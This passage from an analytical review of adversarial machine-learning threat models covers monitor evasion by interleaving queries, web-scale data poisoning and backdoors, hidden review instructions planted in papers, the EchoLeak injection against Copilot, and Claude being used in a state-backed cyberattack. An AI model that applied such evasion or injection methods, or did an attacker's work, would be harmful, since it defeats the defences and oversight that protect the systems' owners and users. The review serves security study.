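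Retraining also makes evasion harder, since an attack that worked last month may fail today. An attacker who buys a commercial detector to practise on may therefore have a different model from the one deployed. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring the effect of retraining.

All of this holds only if ordinary security works. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that an attacker who got into a supplier's training data could attack all of that supplier's customers at once. They consider this unlikely, but a supplier that plans only for the typical attacker would be unprepared for it.

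### Access through the surrounding system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, make the same complaint about evasion research in general. Researchers usually give the attacker direct, unrestricted access to a model, whereas a real attacker has to reach the model through the system around it. They acknowledge that direct access is the worst case, but they object that it has become the standard test, so a defence counts only if it is built into the model and almost perfect.

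Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital. A model is used to detect staff who open patients' records without a good reason, and a nurse or doctor hides one improper request among innocent-looking ones. The attacker in that paper has full access to the detection model, which the IT department would normally control. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker also knows about 30 per cent of all requests, or nearly 25,000 of the some 82,500 made each week. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 requests a week. This may be too low, since one patient can generate several requests, but even ten per patient would give only 1,400.

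They also examine four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems:

| Target | Attacker | How the attacker reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI's face recognition | Outside researchers | A misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Outside researchers | The filter wrote its scores into the headers of emails |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | Kaspersky's own researchers | The service accepted unlimited queries |
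| Face recognition used in China's tax system | Two criminals | A modified phone bypassed the camera and supplied fake images |

Only the last case was a real crime, and the criminals succeeded by trial and error. The Clearview researchers found a way to obtain the model but did not attack it. The knowledge base probably overrepresents researchers, because they can publish their findings and criminals have good reason not to. In all four cases, ordinary security measures could have prevented the attack or made it harder.

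One such measure is to watch for suspicious queries. Evasion attacks typically try many slightly different versions of one input, which honest users rarely do. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm if a new one closely resembles any of them. Without the monitor, every attack on their adversarially trained image classifier eventually succeeded, after an average of about 21 queries for a gradient attack and 72 for an attack that used only the model's outputs. With the monitor, the gradient attack succeeded before the alarm in 7 of 100 attempts, and the output-only attack in 13 of 100.

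The attacker can respond by sending unrelated images between the suspicious ones. With 35 rounds of these between attempts, both attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps let nearly all of them through. They reply that the attacker has to guess how much history the monitor keeps and send extra queries. But the gradient attack needed only about seven rounds, so even gaps of 50 would add only about 350 harmless queries. An attacker who has a copy of the model, or a good surrogate, can also prepare the attack offline, where the monitor can't detect it.

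"Access" covers many situations between these extremes. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds, from control of the whole training process to the ability to change what a sensor records. Access to the models that run electricity grids can vary widely. Most studies of attacks on these models assume an attacker who knows everything about the grid and the model's inputs, according to *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023). A customer who tampers with a home smart meter knows almost nothing about either but can still feed the model false readings.

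Bitton and colleagues also describe how a typical production system screens new data and retrained models. It checks the data for anomalies, tests the retrained model on data it has not seen, and tries it on a small part of the live traffic before switching over. These steps should catch an attack that makes a model generally worse, but they offer little protection against a backdoor.

### Sixty dollars' worth of training data

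Developers have much less control over training data they collect from the open web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others worked out two ways to exploit this.

The first works because large image collections, such as LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled, by which time some domain registrations have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose what later developers download from it. Carlini and others estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Earlier experiments had found that a share this small could be enough for some attacks on models trained on captioned images.

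The second attack targets Wikipedia, which many developers download as a snapshot. The snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot reaches it. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain it. Carlini and others estimated that an attacker could alter about 6.5 per cent of articles this way if nothing else stopped them.

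They warned the people who maintain the datasets before publishing. To prevent the first attack, they proposed publishing each image's address with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so that developers can reject replaced pictures. Several maintainers have since added hashes, although strict checking also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking the snapshot in random order or delaying it until editors have had time to undo vandalism. Neither remedy helps with newly collected web pages, which have no trusted earlier version.

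The more important change since 2023 is that attackers seem to need less data. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to insert a backdoor, regardless of the size of the training set, and someone who can publish 250 web pages doesn't have to buy any domains. The attacker still cannot be sure that the developer will collect those pages and keep them after filtering. Both papers demonstrate what an attacker could do. Neither reports that anyone has done it, though a developer might never notice if someone had.

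### Hidden instructions and copied models

There is clearer evidence of attacks on language models that read other people's text. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding 17 research papers containing instructions to AI systems, such as to give a positive review only, hidden in text that was white or too small to read. The researchers apparently hoped that some reviewers would use a chatbot to review the papers. They controlled one document each, needed no queries to the model, and knew nothing about it except that it might read their paper. *Nikkei*'s finding does not establish that the instructions changed any reviews.

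The EchoLeak attack took much more skill. In June 2025, Aim Security described how a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's files and messages, send confidential data to an outsider. The victim did not have to click on anything. The attack had to get past several protections, including a classifier meant to detect planted instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. As with most of the MITRE cases, the known attackers were researchers.

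Attackers now copy models through queries on a scale that early theorists hardly considered. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. The companies were allegedly after particular abilities, such as coding. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which many honest customers would exceed, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them.

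The accusation is based on Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Firms choose which incidents to disclose, and an attack by a foreign rival is less embarrassing to report than a careless mistake. So published incidents can show that a kind of attack happens, but they are poor evidence of how often.

### Cheaper skill and labour

Many of the limits in this section come from the effort an attack takes. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained in 2022 why adversarial examples were not a priority there. In remarks that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, he said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common pattern, not doing the optimisation.

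That is software engineering, and AI systems have since become much better at it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although some of the passwords it reported finding didn't work. The case shows that AI can do much of an attacker's work, but the targets were ordinary computer systems, so it doesn't show that AI can defeat a well-defended classifier.

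The evidence on attacks against learned systems is older and less alarming. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini and others asked AI agents to break published defences against adversarial examples. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75 per cent of them, but only 13 per cent of the defences as implemented in the original research code. The models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, so these figures are better read as a lower limit on what newer models can do.

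AI reduces the labour an attack takes, which weakens some assumptions about attackers more than others. A designer can no longer assume that attackers cannot write a thousand different phishing pages or learn how a browser displays them. But AI does not by itself give attackers write access to a protected training set or let them see alerts that go only to the administrator. Limits on access should therefore last longer than limits on skill, unless AI also makes it easier to break into the machines that enforce the access limits.

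### What practitioners say about their own systems

Early surveys mostly found that practitioners were not thinking about these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several from 2020 to 2022. Most of the 28 companies surveyed by Kumar and others did not know how to respond to an attack on a machine learning system, and the companies worried most about poisoning. Boenisch and others found that many developers had never thought about securing their models. In later interviews by Bieringer and others, a third of developers felt insecure about such attacks, but most did not understand them well enough to protect a system. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but the few results in the incident database give no sign that this happened.

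For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) used an anonymous questionnaire between April and July 2023 to ask 271 AI practitioners in industry which outsiders could access their company's data and models. Of these, 6.6 per cent said that outsiders had access to the training data, and 7.7 per cent said that the model was public. A system open to a white-box evasion attack was described by 4.1 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for a black-box one.

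They then compared the number of queries that outsiders could send with the number that published attacks need:

| Queries | Respondents whose system allows this many | Papers on black-box evasion | Papers on copying models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
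| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a middle range of query counts that is rare in practice, and they want more attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch matters less than it appears from the table, because an attack also works on any system that allows more queries than it needs. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24 per cent of these systems, and one that needs 100 against about 29 per cent. Only an attack that needs a handful of queries would be possible against many more, up to about 44 per cent.

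The comparison for poisoning is less convincing. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. Grosse and colleagues compared this with the share of training data that companies take from public sources and found few companies in that range, since most used either hardly any public data or a great deal. But an attacker does not control all the public data a company uses. Sixty dollars bought control of 0.01 per cent of a training set, so most of these papers were even further from practice than the survey implies.

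Companies that don't use public data can still be exposed through third-party models. Of the respondents, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned such a model, so they depend on how carefully someone else chose the original training data.

Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners. Most respondents worked in Europe or North America, and 70 left part of the questionnaire unanswered. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample, which this was not. They also excluded people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about assistants that read emails and web pages.

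Practitioners can report only the access they know about. Grosse and colleagues asked how detectable an attack would be, on a scale from 1 to 100, but dropped the question because the answers centred on 50 and were uninformative. In the 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* from IBM, which sells security products, 13 per cent of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8 per cent did not know whether they had had one. All 600 organisations surveyed had suffered a data breach, so 13 per cent is not the rate among companies in general.

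### Attackers who have not appeared yet

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs. A company should estimate how likely an attack is from what the attacker would gain and spend, multiply that likelihood by the damage, and pay for a defence only if it costs less than the result. On this reasoning, a company whose phishing detector performs poorly on blurred logos should fix that before defending against gradient-based attacks.

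Defenders of the stricter approach reply that today's attackers use simple methods because they work. If the detector learns to read blurred logos, phishers will try something else, as spammers did when they moved their text into images in 2006. Judging by past attacks therefore underestimates what attackers would do against a better defence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that nobody can rule out powerful future attackers. They consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, even if companies have more urgent problems.

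The weight this reply deserves depends on how quickly a defender can react. The owner of a spam filter that retrains every week can wait for a new trick to appear and lose a few days' mail. A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, and a backdoor the model learned this year may still be there when somebody uses it. When a defender can't react quickly, the relevant attackers include everyone who will try during the system's lifetime, with whatever tools they have by then.
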